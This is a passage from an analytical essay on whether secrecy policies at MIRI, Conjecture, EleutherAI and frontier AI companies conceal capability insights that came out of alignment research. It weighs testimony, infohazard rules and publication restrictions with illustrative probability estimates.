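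Soares accepted that the policy would make it harder to recruit, raise money and get feedback from researchers elsewhere. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*. A commenter there, who planned a dissertation on AI systems with limited agency, said it would be frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had. The loss of feedback also affects the count. An outside engineer might see at once that a feared idea doesn't work or has been common knowledge for years. Without such people, an organisation is more likely to keep treating a worthless idea as a dangerous secret.

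### What became of the 2017 programme

In 2018 Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon, and that some colleagues hoped it might eventually provide a way to work on the whole list of basic alignment problems. By December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but was disappointed with the concrete results. A year later it stopped treating the programme as its main effort. Soares wrote in MIRI's 2020 update that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep focusing on it. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) more mildly reported "less concrete progress than we expected".

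The 2017 programme had been MIRI's largest focus for several years. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 across all its work, including the cost of moving staff out of the city during the pandemic. After the decision, some of the programme's staff left, some moved to other research, and some tried to rescue it.

The rescue did not revive the programme. In the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, repeated Soares's verdict and wrote that MIRI had given the programme smaller-scale support in 2021 and 2022. He announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* confirmed the new priorities, though MIRI still supported several technical research programmes. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called an ambitious research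 push the right bet at the time but said it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". This was apparently the same programme, though the employee dated it to 2020 and 2021.

Hardly any technical content has become public since these verdicts. In 2020 Soares described an attempt to find workable foundations for AI that people can align without relying on methods like gradient descent, but this added little to what he had written in 2018. Neither the 2020 update nor the 2024 one describes a technical result from the programme or mentions a capability insight.

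MIRI's silence about capability insights is weak evidence that it had none. By December 2024 MIRI considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments acted together to suspend frontier AI research. An organisation with that belief would keep any capability insight to itself and would have no particular reason to announce that it had none, so its silence is about equally likely either way. The admission of failure is better evidence, since MIRI had obvious reasons to tell its donors about a success, even without technical details.

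### Accounts by former researchers

People who worked at MIRI can provide some information, but secrecy inside the organisation limits what any one of them knows. Jessica Taylor, a researcher there from 2015 to 2017, wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) that MIRI became very secretive about research as its leaders came to expect AGI sooner. Many of her colleagues had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She recalls that researchers were told not even to ask each other what they were working on, because a truthful answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were supposed to talk to an executive, who could put people with similar projects in touch. Former colleagues dispute parts of Taylor's account, and it covers only the beginning of the 2017 programme. But if the secrecy worked roughly as she remembers, a researcher would have had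 little chance of hearing about a capability insight at MIRI, even if there was one.

Taylor also says people discouraged her even from writing a blog post estimating when AI would be developed, because they thought a serious public conversation about the topic would bring AI closer. She later did similar forecasting work in public. Such a forecast contains no method for improving an AI system, so it would add nothing to N, however long its author kept it private.

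A later project, separate from the 2017 programme, is better documented. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) discusses a small team that Kwa joined in September 2022, and includes comments from three of his teammates. The team first studied the possibility that an AI system's abilities will suddenly generalise further than its alignment does, then moved on to the basic nature of goal-directed thinking. Soares mentored the team loosely, for about one week in six.

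As Kwa understood the arrangement, members needed Soares's approval to share his ideas outside the group but could share their own as they saw fit. The two kinds of idea were hard to separate because the project was meant to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing anything, the team would have had to work out which of its insights came from which of his. Kwa thinks this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all. An idea could therefore stay private because of its origin, even if no one had judged it dangerous.

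According to Kwa, the reasoning behind these rules was that Soares and Yudkowsky have a mindset useful for both alignment and capabilities. The fear was that if the team discussed its work with other alignment researchers, the mindset would spread through their community to OpenAI and speed up capability research there. Kwa came to think that the team had too little evidence for this and should have shared more. Jeremy Gillen, who joined the project later, found the rules basically reasonable.

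Kwa also reports that Soares would not tell the team about most of his detailed models of the subject, because they were "adjacent to capabilities insights". This is the most direct evidence that anyone at MIRI believed they had ideas that could advance capabilities, but it does not show that the ideas would have worked. He could withhold an idea merely because he thought it might help capabilities, and most ideas in AI research fail when tried. Nobody outside a small circle has been able to check the ones he withheld.

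The team members agreed that they had produced little, though several valued what they had learned. Kwa was "underwhelmed" by the output, and he had become less concerned about sharing most of it because a year of work had led to no impressive research. Gillen said the project had failed by the standard of solving any part of alignment. Vivek Hebbar was still somewhat excited about a direction he had started in the project's last months. Soares, who had only skimmed the conversation, did not dispute the results, but said he had agreed reluctantly to mentor the team and had never promised much of his time.

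Gillen described a typical piece of the work, in which he wanted a simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with an agent that represented the world as a network of linked probabilities, so that it could replace one part with a more detailed version and leave the goal alone. Peter Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. When they fixed that, they found that the agent had to predict its own future planning. This problem is part of the motivation for work that MIRI had already published, including logical induction. Gillen learned a lot, but said that the exercise led to no insights that were new to other people.

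Late in the project, the team showed its research to Buck Shlegeris, an alignment researcher who had previously worked at MIRI. Kwa says Shlegeris pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. The main problem was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to remain. This is also a reason to worry less about a leak, since OpenAI would learn little from ideas close to what computer scientists already think.

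Kwa suggested that a team like his could work in public until it started to produce impressive results and only then go private. Secrecy would be much more informative under that rule, because outsiders would know that a team that went quiet thought it had found something.

### Failure at alignment and useful by-products

There is a good argument that the 2017 programme probably found few capability insights, because it failed at its own aim. It was looking for a broadly applicable alternative to gradient descent, which would interest every AI developer, even if MIRI cared about it only because people could understand the resulting systems. The most dangerous thing the programme could have discovered was therefore close to what it was trying to discover, and MIRI's leaders lost hope of achieving that aim.

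In the known examples from elsewhere in the field, capability researchers also used alignment research that had succeeded. RLHF did not solve alignment, but it did what its developers built it to do, and the induction heads researchers largely explained the mechanism they were studying. The list of known examples is incomplete, so this pattern may not hold for the missing ones, but there is no obvious reason why hidden insights would come mainly from failed research.

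Soares judged the programme by whether it had a real chance of making the first AGI systems safe, and he lost hope partly because progress was too slow to meet that deadline. A technique can be useless for that purpose and still save a developer a tenth of its computing costs. Soares was also unsure whether the fault lay in MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory, and in 2020 he still had some hope for the theory. If the execution was at fault, MIRI may have sound ideas that it failed to turn into working software.

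While working on MIRI's new research directions, Soares came across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, a question from MIRI's older research about how a reasoning system can trust a successor that reasons as it does. The solution has no obvious use in an AI product, but it shows that the research could lead to results the researchers were not looking for.

To count as a capability insight, though, a by-product would have to help the kind of AI that companies build, and MIRI had deliberately avoided working on that kind. Companies have since made most of their progress by training ever larger neural networks with gradient descent. Bourgon wrote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that, after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some at MIRI found it more plausible that people could build world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. Soares had said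 in 2018 that MIRI's research was least likely to matter for capabilities in this situation, where deep learning was already close to AGI.

The evidence moderately favours the conclusion that MIRI's secrecy hid few capability insights. Someone might have started with a 30 percent estimate that the 2017 programme had found an important one. If the programme was two or three times as likely to fail without such an insight as with one, its failure should lower that estimate to between 12 and 18 percent. This range is a judgement, and it applies only to important insights. The programme is more likely to have found minor ones despite failing, and the ideas that Soares kept from Kwa's team may include some of either kind.

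The case is stronger for M, the number of advances that alignment research has caused, because MIRI builds no commercial AI systems, so an insight it withheld could have contributed to an advance only by leaking. A leak through former staff would be hard to trace, but none of the researchers quoted here describes one. Kwa, who worked under rules meant to prevent leaks, came to doubt that his team had much to leak.

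## Smaller organisations and individual researchers

MIRI withheld results of every kind, whereas Conjecture, an alignment start-up that Connor Leahy co-founded in March 2022, sought to keep only capability insights secret. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) applies to information that could speed up the development of AGI, but not to information that would only damage the company's reputation.

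Conjecture expected its staff to come across such information. It wrote that some of them were sure to work on hazardous projects, because ideas for making AI systems more powerful can arise during alignment research. In an online comment from before the policy existed, Leahy suggested that this could happen because poor alignment may be one of the main limits on how useful current models are, so even a small advance in alignment could make them more capable. These were forecasts by a company only a few months old, and they do not show that it found any such ideas.

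### From secret project to publication

Under the policy, the leader of each new project met Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", and they chose one of three levels of disclosure. Anyone could hear about a public project. Only members of certain groups could hear about a private one, such as the staff of Conjecture and of Redwood Research, another alignment organisation. For a secret project, Conjecture kept a written list of the people who knew about it, and they could discuss it only with each other.

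Any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" was secret by default. Anyone could also ask for a project to be secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. But an employee could discuss an idea without treating it as secret if they expected it to help with alignment and thought it had only a very small chance of improving capabilities.

Conjecture preferred to classify whole projects rather than single ideas, because people struggle to keep track of many small secrets. It accepted that this would hide more than necessary. As at MIRI, much of what stayed secret could therefore be harmless, and outsiders could not work out how many insights were hidden even if they knew how many projects were secret.

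Conjecture also suggested that if an employee suspected some of a public project's experiments would improve capabilities, those experiments should be split off into a secret project to find out how dangerous they were. The company could make them public if they turned out to be safe. Otherwise they would stay secret, and the public project would continue without the work most likely to provide an example of alignment research advancing capabilities.

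Conjecture's policy required two rounds of approval before a team could publish a secret result. First, every member of the project and the coordinator had to agree to move the result from secret to private. Then every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders had to agree to make it public. When Conjecture published the policy, it was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger and John Wentworth as the outsiders, but had not yet confirmed anyone.

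One reader pointed out that under these rules a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it. If each team member has a 90 percent chance of agreeing, independently of the others, a team of three will agree unanimously 73 percent of the time and a team of ten only 35 percent. Another reader warned that consulting outsiders can easily take months when it should take days. Some harmless results would probably have stayed unpublished only because releasing them was too much trouble.

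These rules concern who may know about a result, and none prevented Conjecture from using it. The company had its own models, which it did not release by default, so it could have used a secret method to improve them without leaking it. That would count as a capability advance, though it would speed up AI much less than the same method would at OpenAI.

### Why outsiders cannot count the secrets

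Conjecture wanted only people with a need to know, even inside the company, to learn how many secret projects it had, who worked on them and what they were about. Employees could say that they worked on secret projects but could reveal nothing more.

Conjecture's policy asked staff to be honest about the existence of hidden work if someone asked them directly. At a conference, an employee could tell a researcher from another organisation that Conjecture had private and secret projects, even if the employee worked on none of them. That answer would not reveal how many such projects there were. Further guidelines advised staff that it was usually safer to talk about other work and not imply that they knew anything hazardous. Staff also had to share secret and private information in conversation rather than in writing where possible, which leaves fewer documents for anyone who later tries to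 reconstruct what happened.

Conjecture also treated some published knowledge as hazardous. Of the policy's five examples of presumptive infohazards, three are new code, a new technique and a new theory for training networks faster, and two concern techniques already in the literature. Staff could not reveal to outsiders that Conjecture had used such a technique, or even that it was interested in one, because this might draw other people's attention to the technique.

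These last two examples affect a different part of the count. Suppose an alignment researcher elsewhere publishes a method that happens to speed up training, and Conjecture adopts it. The insight is public, so it does not reduce *d*, the share of insights that researchers disclose. But Conjecture conceals the adoption, so *c*, the chance that an adopter gives public credit, is zero in this case. Outsiders could miss the advance even if they read everything the alignment field had published.

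As coordinator, Leahy was the only person with automatic access to every secret project. A reader suggested that at least two people should know everything, so that Leahy would have someone to discuss strategy with. The outside reviewers could not have served this purpose, because they would normally have seen only results the team already wanted to publish.

In March 2026 Leahy announced that Conjecture was closing down and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Conjecture's 2022 policy did not specify when secrets would expire or what should happen to them if the company closed. None of the usual examples in the debate, such as RLHF and induction heads, came from Conjecture's secret projects. We would expect this whether the projects found nothing or the secrecy worked. Leahy knows more about the projects than anyone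 else, but he has little reason to publish a way to speed up the development of superintelligence because he campaigns against it.

### The chance of a leak

Conjecture justified its separation of projects with a short calculation. Suppose each person at the company keeps all of its secrets with probability *q*, independently of everyone else. The probability that *n* people all do so is *q* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *qⁿ*. For 30 people, the policy gives these results:

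| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture concluded that secrets would get out if everyone at the company knew them. The chance of a leak grows quickly with the number of people. Conjecture's *A retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) records that the company started with three founders and five early employees. If each of those eight people were 95 percent reliable, the chance that all of them would keep every secret would be 66 percent. For five people, it would be 77 percent.

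The percentages for each person are illustrative, and the assumption of independence is doubtful. Colleagues share habits, so if one is discreet, the others are more likely to be. Suppose a company is equally likely to be careful, with each person 99 percent reliable, or careless, with each 91 percent reliable. The average is still 95 percent, but the chance that all 30 people keep every secret is about 40 percent, nearly twice the policy's figure. The policy also describes conditions that would affect many people at once. Most employees got much of their social life from colleagues, and Conjecture expected that people who felt stressed or isolated by secret work would be more likely to talk.

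The calculation also leaves out time. Conjecture observed that a secret is easier to keep for a month than for ten years. If the 95 percent refers to a single year, the chance that a group of five keeps its secrets for five years is 28 percent rather than 77 percent.

However, these figures are a poor estimate of *u*, the probability that a withheld insight improves somebody's AI system. With 30 people who are each 95 percent reliable, there is a 79 percent chance that at least one of them reveals at least one secret, but the chance that any particular secret gets out is lower. The listener may also have no use for it, as with the romantic partners to whom the policy warns staff not to brag. Even a listener who builds AI systems would have to understand the idea, believe it and test it. Leo Gao, who co-founded the research group EleutherAI with Leahy, has argued that people in AI mostly ignore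 ideas that come without strong evidence or the support of a respected researcher.

A capability advance that came from a leak would almost certainly not appear among the visible examples. Conjecture asked its staff to sign nondisclosure agreements and threatened to dismiss anyone who deliberately broke the policy, so a developer who learned a method from a leak could hardly name the source in a paper.

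### What EleutherAI did not release

Leahy has also described withheld discoveries at EleutherAI. The group began in 2020 as an online community of volunteers who wanted to build an open-source version of GPT-3, and it acquired a reputation for releasing everything, which Leahy disputed. He wrote that the group had discovered a number of things that it "decided to delay or not release at all for precisely such infohazard reasons". He added that Conjecture was stricter still, with security that a volunteer community could not have.

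Leahy's account is first-hand, since he was one of EleutherAI's founders and leaders. It is also specific enough that other members, who would have known about at least some of the discoveries, could have contradicted it if it were false. But Leahy did not name any of the discoveries, say how many there were or explain what they would have made possible. He mentioned delays as well as permanent secrets, so EleutherAI may have since published some of the discoveries, and outsiders could have read them without realising that the group had held them back.

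He also had reasons to make the claim, since he was defending EleutherAI and explaining why his new company's approach was less of a change than people thought. A group that has made dangerous discoveries and kept them quiet looks talented and responsible, and nobody can check whether the discoveries were any good. In another comment he wrote that EleutherAI had done "an astoundingly good job" of not releasing every interesting result. None of this makes the claim untrue, but he could have sincerely believed it even if the discoveries were worth very little.

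Some people who work on AI think this is a common mistake. Gao wrote that it is "genuinely hard to come up with ideas that help capabilities a lot" and that the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. Another researcher agreed and added that people outside the leading companies tend to overestimate how new their ideas are, because so much frontier work is secret. Fear can make this worse, because someone too worried to test an idea never learns that it fails and may go on thinking of it as a dangerous insight. Gao was speaking about alignment researchers in general and did not mention the discoveries at EleutherAI, but he was one of the people best placed to know about them.

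It is also unclear whether the discoveries belong in the count. EleutherAI spent much of its effort building and releasing language models. If a volunteer found a better way to train one, that was capability research, whatever the group's motives for keeping it quiet. Only discoveries that came out of alignment work would add to *N*, the number of capability insights that alignment researchers have found, and Leahy did not say whether these did.

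His testimony is good evidence that EleutherAI withheld things it considered hazardous, but much weaker evidence that alignment research had produced ideas that could improve the strongest AI systems.

Claims about undisclosed capability insights may still be checkable. When Tamsin Leake, an alignment researcher, urged others to stop publishing ideas about AI, one critic objected that alignment work had produced very few capability insights, if any, and asked Leake for a few examples. If they were too dangerous to mention, the critic wanted Leake to say so, and suggested that a trusted third party might then confirm the claim without revealing the details. Such confirmation would be much stronger evidence than another general statement, especially if the third party knew enough about training large models to recognise a worthless idea.

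Outsiders also cannot treat the number of such claims as a minimum or a maximum. Conjecture's guidelines discouraged staff from hinting at hazardous knowledge, so the people who take secrecy most seriously may never claim to have any. Others may claim it too readily. Conjecture tried to remove one reason for doing so by telling its staff that access to a secret was no sign of status.

### Private circulation

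Few organisations have written rules as detailed as Conjecture's. The 2023 instalment of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on Conjecture quotes the company as saying that many others were "verbally supportive" of its policy but none had publicly committed to a similar one. Elsewhere, researchers mostly decide case by case, and their decisions leave even less of a record.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan recommend that researchers first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organisations, and publish work with low potential widely. They regard foundational insights as the riskiest, because these can lead to major changes in how developers design or train networks. Methods for detecting what a network has learned seem safer to them, and further examples of known phenomena safer still.

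If researchers follow this advice, the published record will overrepresent minor findings relative to foundational ones. An outsider who estimates the risk of interpretability research from published papers will underestimate it, because those papers will cover the safest parts of the research. This bias may be temporary, since Hobbhahn and Chan propose private circulation only as a first stage, but they do not say how long that stage should last. Newcomers are usually outside the trusted circle, so even people who work in the field may not know which findings are circulating privately.

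In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Soares (2023) asked researchers to keep their work closed to the extent that it could significantly advance the frontier of capabilities. They could share it freely within a network of people from several organisations, all of whom would commit not to use it to advance that frontier. Conjecture's policy contains no such commitment. If the network's members kept their commitment, *u* would be close to zero even though many people knew the insights.

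Soares did not think this was urgent in 2023. He guessed that interpretability was not yet close to such insights, and thought secrecy would hinder the field's growth. But he expected the field to find serious capability improvements before it was good enough to prevent a catastrophe, and thought it would have to start working privately before then. A commenter who agreed proposed that researchers "go dark" once they felt they were making real progress. Under such a rule, the public record would be fairly complete while the research was weak, but would omit the most important advances as the research improved.

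Leake wanted to go much further, believing that almost any idea about AI could be hazardous and that researchers should share such ideas only in private, with alignment researchers they trust. Leake also thought that drawing attention to an idea already in circulation could do harm, which is the reasoning behind Conjecture's rule on known techniques. If alignment researchers had followed this advice from the start, there would be practically no visible examples of capability advances to count, however many insights they had found.

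There is little sign that they have. Gao and others replied that fear of saying things harms alignment research, and that useful capability ideas are rarer than Leake assumed. Neel Nanda had taken a similar position in his contribution to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, writing that getting good at interpretability seemed so important that he was "pretty opposed to secrecy or paralysis". He thought researchers should consider whether a result would directly help someone working on capabilities, but that tracing every indirect effect was too difficult and paralysing to be worthwhile. He wanted a large field with many academics, and accepted that some would be excited about capabilities. He also thought people new to the field worried far too much.

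Nanda's view matters for the count because he has been influential in interpretability. He made an exception to disclosure for results that directly help capabilities, and those are the most likely to become visible examples. If most researchers in the field share his view, secrecy could therefore help explain the shortage of examples from it, even though they publish nearly everything else. A researcher could publish 95 percent of their results and still withhold the only one that would have been counted.

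In the comments on the same post, one participant thought researchers were publishing too much and named Anthropic's work on transformer circuits, which includes the induction heads research. Another thought interpretability researchers published too little for wider audiences. Neither offered a count. A third, who had students in Melbourne working on alignment, wanted to recruit many more academics and expected this to weaken the influence of LessWrong's norms on what people publish. Academics need publications for their careers, so a field with more of them should withhold less research.

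Some kinds of research are also harder to do in secret than others. A commenter on Soares's appeal argued that interpretability tools improve when thousands of people use them, report faults and make small changes, as happened with the standard software for building neural networks. A team can develop a theory privately, but a tool that nobody else uses will probably stay bad. If the commenter is right, private circulation removes more theoretical insights from the record than practical ones.

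Apollo Research, which Hobbhahn co-founded, linked to his and Chan's post when it launched in May 2023. Orthogonal, Leake's organisation, linked to Conjecture's policy in its launch announcement. Both small organisations therefore knew of these proposals, but the links do not show how much either has withheld.

The clearest individual testimony comes from a commenter on *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* (2023), a post that criticises this kind of caution. The commenter described a rule for interesting ideas that anyone building AGI would necessarily discover, which was to discuss them openly only after somebody else had published them. The commenter reported reasoning this way "all the time", and found the decisions stressful because there would never be a way to know whether they were right.

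A researcher who follows this rule can have several correct insights and never appear on the list. The ideas eventually become public under other people's names. Each one adds to *N* but not to *M*, the number of advances that alignment research has caused, because the other discoverer did not need the alignment researcher's help. The commenter's ideas may also have been wrong, in which case nobody else would ever publish them.

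### Research that nobody does

Some people avoid a project because they fear what they might discover. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried That Would Advance Timelines* calls both this and leaving research unpublished "individual withdrawal", a term that covers anything that people worried about AI decline to do for fear of speeding it up. Treating the two together may be sensible when estimating how strategy affects alignment research as a whole. The count has to separate them, because a project that was avoided never produced an insight to withhold.

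Advice to avoid certain projects is easy to find. The post quotes Justin Shovelain and Elliot Mckernon of Convergence Analysis, a research group, who suggest that people interested in interpretability could work on safer subjects instead, or on safer questions within interpretability. Leake observed that no infrastructure existed for sharing hazardous research privately, and recommended that people keep it to themselves or, if they found that too difficult, stop thinking about AI and do something else, such as play a video game. Stopping would reduce the number of insights that researchers find, while keeping research private would only reduce the number they disclose.

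It is much harder to find out how many people have taken such advice. The post describes students who decide against a doctorate in AI and researchers who turn away from promising lines of work, but does not name any or estimate their number. A commenter complained that the post was exaggerated and treated "the alignment community" as if everyone in it agreed. Most of the grant-funded researchers in the survey described earlier rejected the idea that researchers should forgo alignment work that might advance capabilities. This suggests that only a minority avoid such work outright, although the survey would have missed anyone who had already left the field.

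Abandoned projects bias neither *N* nor *M*, but they matter to anyone estimating what the field would do with less caution. Suppose that, besides finding the 40 insights in the earlier example, alignment researchers dropped projects that would have produced another 10. A search of every private document in the field would not find these 10. If researchers had published them and developers had adopted 60 percent, the higher rate in that example, the field would have caused 6 advances in addition to the 4 in the example. The real number could be lower, because researchers are bad at predicting where a project will lead, and some of the projects they dropped would have failed. They may also find capability insights by accident in the safer projects they choose instead.

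According to the post, avoiding work that might advance capabilities also holds back alignment, because promising alignment work will usually have some implications for capabilities. Researchers who avoid every such project may be left with work that helps neither.

Researchers can be less likely to avoid a worrying experiment when they have a way to keep it secret. A researcher at Conjecture who worried about an experiment could start a secret project, and the company wanted staff to face no social penalty for doing so. An independent researcher with the same worry had no coordinator to consult and often no trusted group to tell. An example missing from the public record is therefore more likely to exist in private at an organisation with rules for keeping secrets than among people who work alone, who are more likely never to have done the research.

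## Frontier AI companies

A capability insight that MIRI withheld could improve a commercial AI system only if somebody leaked it. At a company that trains frontier models, the most capable ones in existence, alignment researchers can show a result to the engineers training the next model without either group publishing it. The probability *u* that a withheld insight improves a system may therefore be well above zero at these companies. If so, secrecy hides advances that alignment research has caused, as well as insights that nobody used.

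A company also has the most reason to withhold the insights it is using. Suppose a hypothetical company's alignment researchers have 20 capability insights, and its engineers use 5 of them. The company keeps 4 of those 5 secret because competitors would want them, but withholds only 3 of the other 15. It looks fairly open because it has published 13 of its 20 insights, or 65 percent. But outsiders can read about only one of the 5 insights that improved its models. A list compiled from publications can therefore omit most of the advances even when a company publishes most of its insights.

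The size of the bias depends on what the companies withhold and how often they use what their alignment researchers find. The companies have said much more about what they withhold than about how often they use these findings.

### OpenAI

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in the future. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. Both expectations apply to an alignment result that could make models more powerful, and the charter doesn't say which takes priority.

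In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading or abusive text. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had withheld the trained model but described the method in a paper from the start, and two students released their own version of the model in August. An outsider counting capability insights would therefore have missed very little.

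In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI published test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the computing power and data used to train it, and the training method. If an alignment researcher's finding had shaped any of these, any credit would have been in the details OpenAI left out. OpenAI gave both competition and safety as reasons for the omissions. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected this to change.

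OpenAI's reports on later models, including o1 and GPT-5, left out the same kinds of detail. One exception is gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights OpenAI released in 2025. Anyone can inspect their architecture, but not their full training process.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, although the company had issued new principles that April. According to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*, the new principles mention AGI twice, while the charter mentions it 12 times. It is unclear whether the 2018 statement about publishing still guides anyone's decisions, but OpenAI's publishing practice has changed as the company predicted in that statement.

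### Anthropic

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides the company's research into three kinds. Capabilities research makes models better at tasks in general, and Anthropic generally doesn't publish it because the company doesn't want to speed up AI progress. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways of training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless, including RLHF and Constitutional AI, in which a model learns from AI feedback based on written principles. Anthropic acknowledges that such techniques are often economically valuable. "Alignment science", which includes interpretability, examines whether models are really aligned and how well the training methods work.

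These categories can hide an example of alignment research advancing capabilities, even if Anthropic publishes all its alignment work. The company classifies work that makes language models more efficient as capabilities research, which it generally doesn't publish. Suppose an interpretability researcher finds that many of a model's attention heads do nothing useful, and an engineer uses the finding to build a more efficient model. Anthropic might publish the researcher's paper but not the engineer's work, so readers wouldn't know that the finding had led to a capability advance.

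Anthropic does not promise to publish all of its research. Olah, who led its interpretability research, wrote that the company considers no research area "blanket safe to publish". The company decides case by case, weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of speeding up capabilities, and sends difficult cases to a formal infohazard review. He thought it would be irresponsible to discuss in detail what the company regards as safe.

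Outsiders therefore know that a review exists but not what its criteria are. In *What organizations other than Conjecture have (esp. public) info-hazard policies?*, a LessWrong question from March 2023, someone quoted Olah's statement and noted that the policy behind it was much less public than Conjecture's. Conjecture's rules at least show which kinds of results its staff would treat as secret.

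The induction heads paper shows how much one decision to publish can affect the count. The commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* who thought Anthropic had published too much admired the work, but expected that releasing it had been "pretty harmful", partly because it inspired work like Hyena. If Anthropic had withheld the paper in 2022 for that reason, the list of known examples would lack its best entry from interpretability, but Anthropic's own engineers could still have used the finding.

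Anthropic also withheld a finished model, the first version of Claude, which it trained in the spring of 2022 and used for safety research. It began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic wrote that it was careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities even when it did not publish how they worked.

In 2026 Anthropic was publishing a lot of alignment research, some of it clearly useful for capabilities work. An April 2026 entry on its *Alignment Science Blog* describes AI agents that propose ideas and run experiments on the open problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Anthropic reports that the agents outperformed human researchers. Its reviewers therefore don't withhold every alignment result that could help someone automate AI research.

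### Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) recounts that the newspaper cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists and described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. According to an extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers about generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several staff members that a paper should come out. One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now releasing the transformer research that Google published in 2017.

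According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind completely blocked some papers that contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or compared Gemini unfavourably with competitors. DeepMind replied, according to Joshua Berkowitz's *Shifting Tides*, that the changes save researchers effort by showing them early what they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

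These accounts all come from one newspaper story, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. They also describe DeepMind's research in general and do not show how many alignment papers the rules delayed or stopped. They date from the spring of 2025, and DeepMind may have tightened or relaxed its rules since then.

A six-month embargo delays a finding's entry into the public record and can change who gets credit for it. Google can use the finding in Gemini before the paper is published. If a rival publishes the same idea in the meantime, later researchers will probably cite the rival. A count made today will also miss findings still under embargo, which are the ones most likely to be in current models.

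### Safety and competition

A company can have both safety and competitive reasons to hide the same result. It might withhold a method that halves the cost of training because it worries about fast AI progress, or because the method is valuable to its business. When OpenAI launched o1 in September 2024, it chose not to show users the model's full reasoning. Its reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and being able to monitor the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Outsiders cannot know which of these reasons would have been enough alone.

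Some details of DeepMind's publication policy fit a commercial motive better than a safety one. Its six-month embargo looks like a commercial rule, because the danger of a result doesn't usually expire after a fixed time, as a commercial lead does. Refusing to publish comparisons that embarrass Gemini has nothing to do with the spread of dangerous ideas. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats the original report's quote from a former DeepMind researcher, who thought the company had come to care more about products and less about getting research out for the public good.

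Secrecy that costs a company money is the best evidence of a safety motive. One commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's statement credited the company for not releasing Claude before ChatGPT, even though an earlier release could probably have attracted a lot of investment and publicity. Anthropic's refusal to publish capabilities research is harder to interpret because it also protects the company's products.

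In a count of advances, whether a company uses a withheld method matters more than why it withheld it. A company can sincerely withhold a method for safety reasons and still train its next model with it. Anthropic feared that publication would speed up the field, but wrote that its capabilities work "generates and improves on" the models it studies.

DeepMind may withhold a safety paper because the paper contains a capability insight, reveals something about Gemini or makes Gemini look bad. Since there are several possible reasons, an unpublished paper is weak evidence of a capability insight, as it is at MIRI.

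### Signs of private use

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that doing safety research isn't enough, and that it was also important to build an organisation able to integrate the latest safety research into real systems as quickly as possible. Alignment findings at Anthropic are therefore meant to reach its next model, though many of those that do may make the model safer without making it more powerful.

Anthropic has regarded one of its own alignment methods as reducing the work of building AI. A few months after publishing Constitutional AI, it said it expected AI to start speeding up AI research. It saw the beginnings of this in models that write code and in Constitutional AI, which had reduced its dependence on human feedback. Constitutional AI was never secret, but unpublished alignment methods could save work too.

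Companies also name alignment methods in the system cards and technical reports that accompany their models. These documents are good evidence that a company used a method, but much weaker evidence that the method improved capabilities. In the GPT-4 report, OpenAI compared the model before and after RLHF on a set of exams, and the average score rose only from 73.7 percent to 74.0 percent. RLHF may still have made GPT-4 far more useful to customers in ways that the exam scores hardly reflect.

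System cards are also a biased source. A company has a strong reason to describe a technique that makes its model refuse dangerous requests. But if an interpretability tool helped its engineers fix an expensive fault in training, that would be one of the technical details that companies now leave out.

Former employees can describe links between research and later products that no official document mentions. Richard Ngo wrote in *What just happened?* that his understanding was that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT. OpenAI had published a paper about WebGPT, but readers could not have known from it that WebGPT's code would end up in a mass-market product. Ngo also considers Sparrow, which DeepMind presented as research on aligning dialogue agents, important for the eventual development of Gemini.

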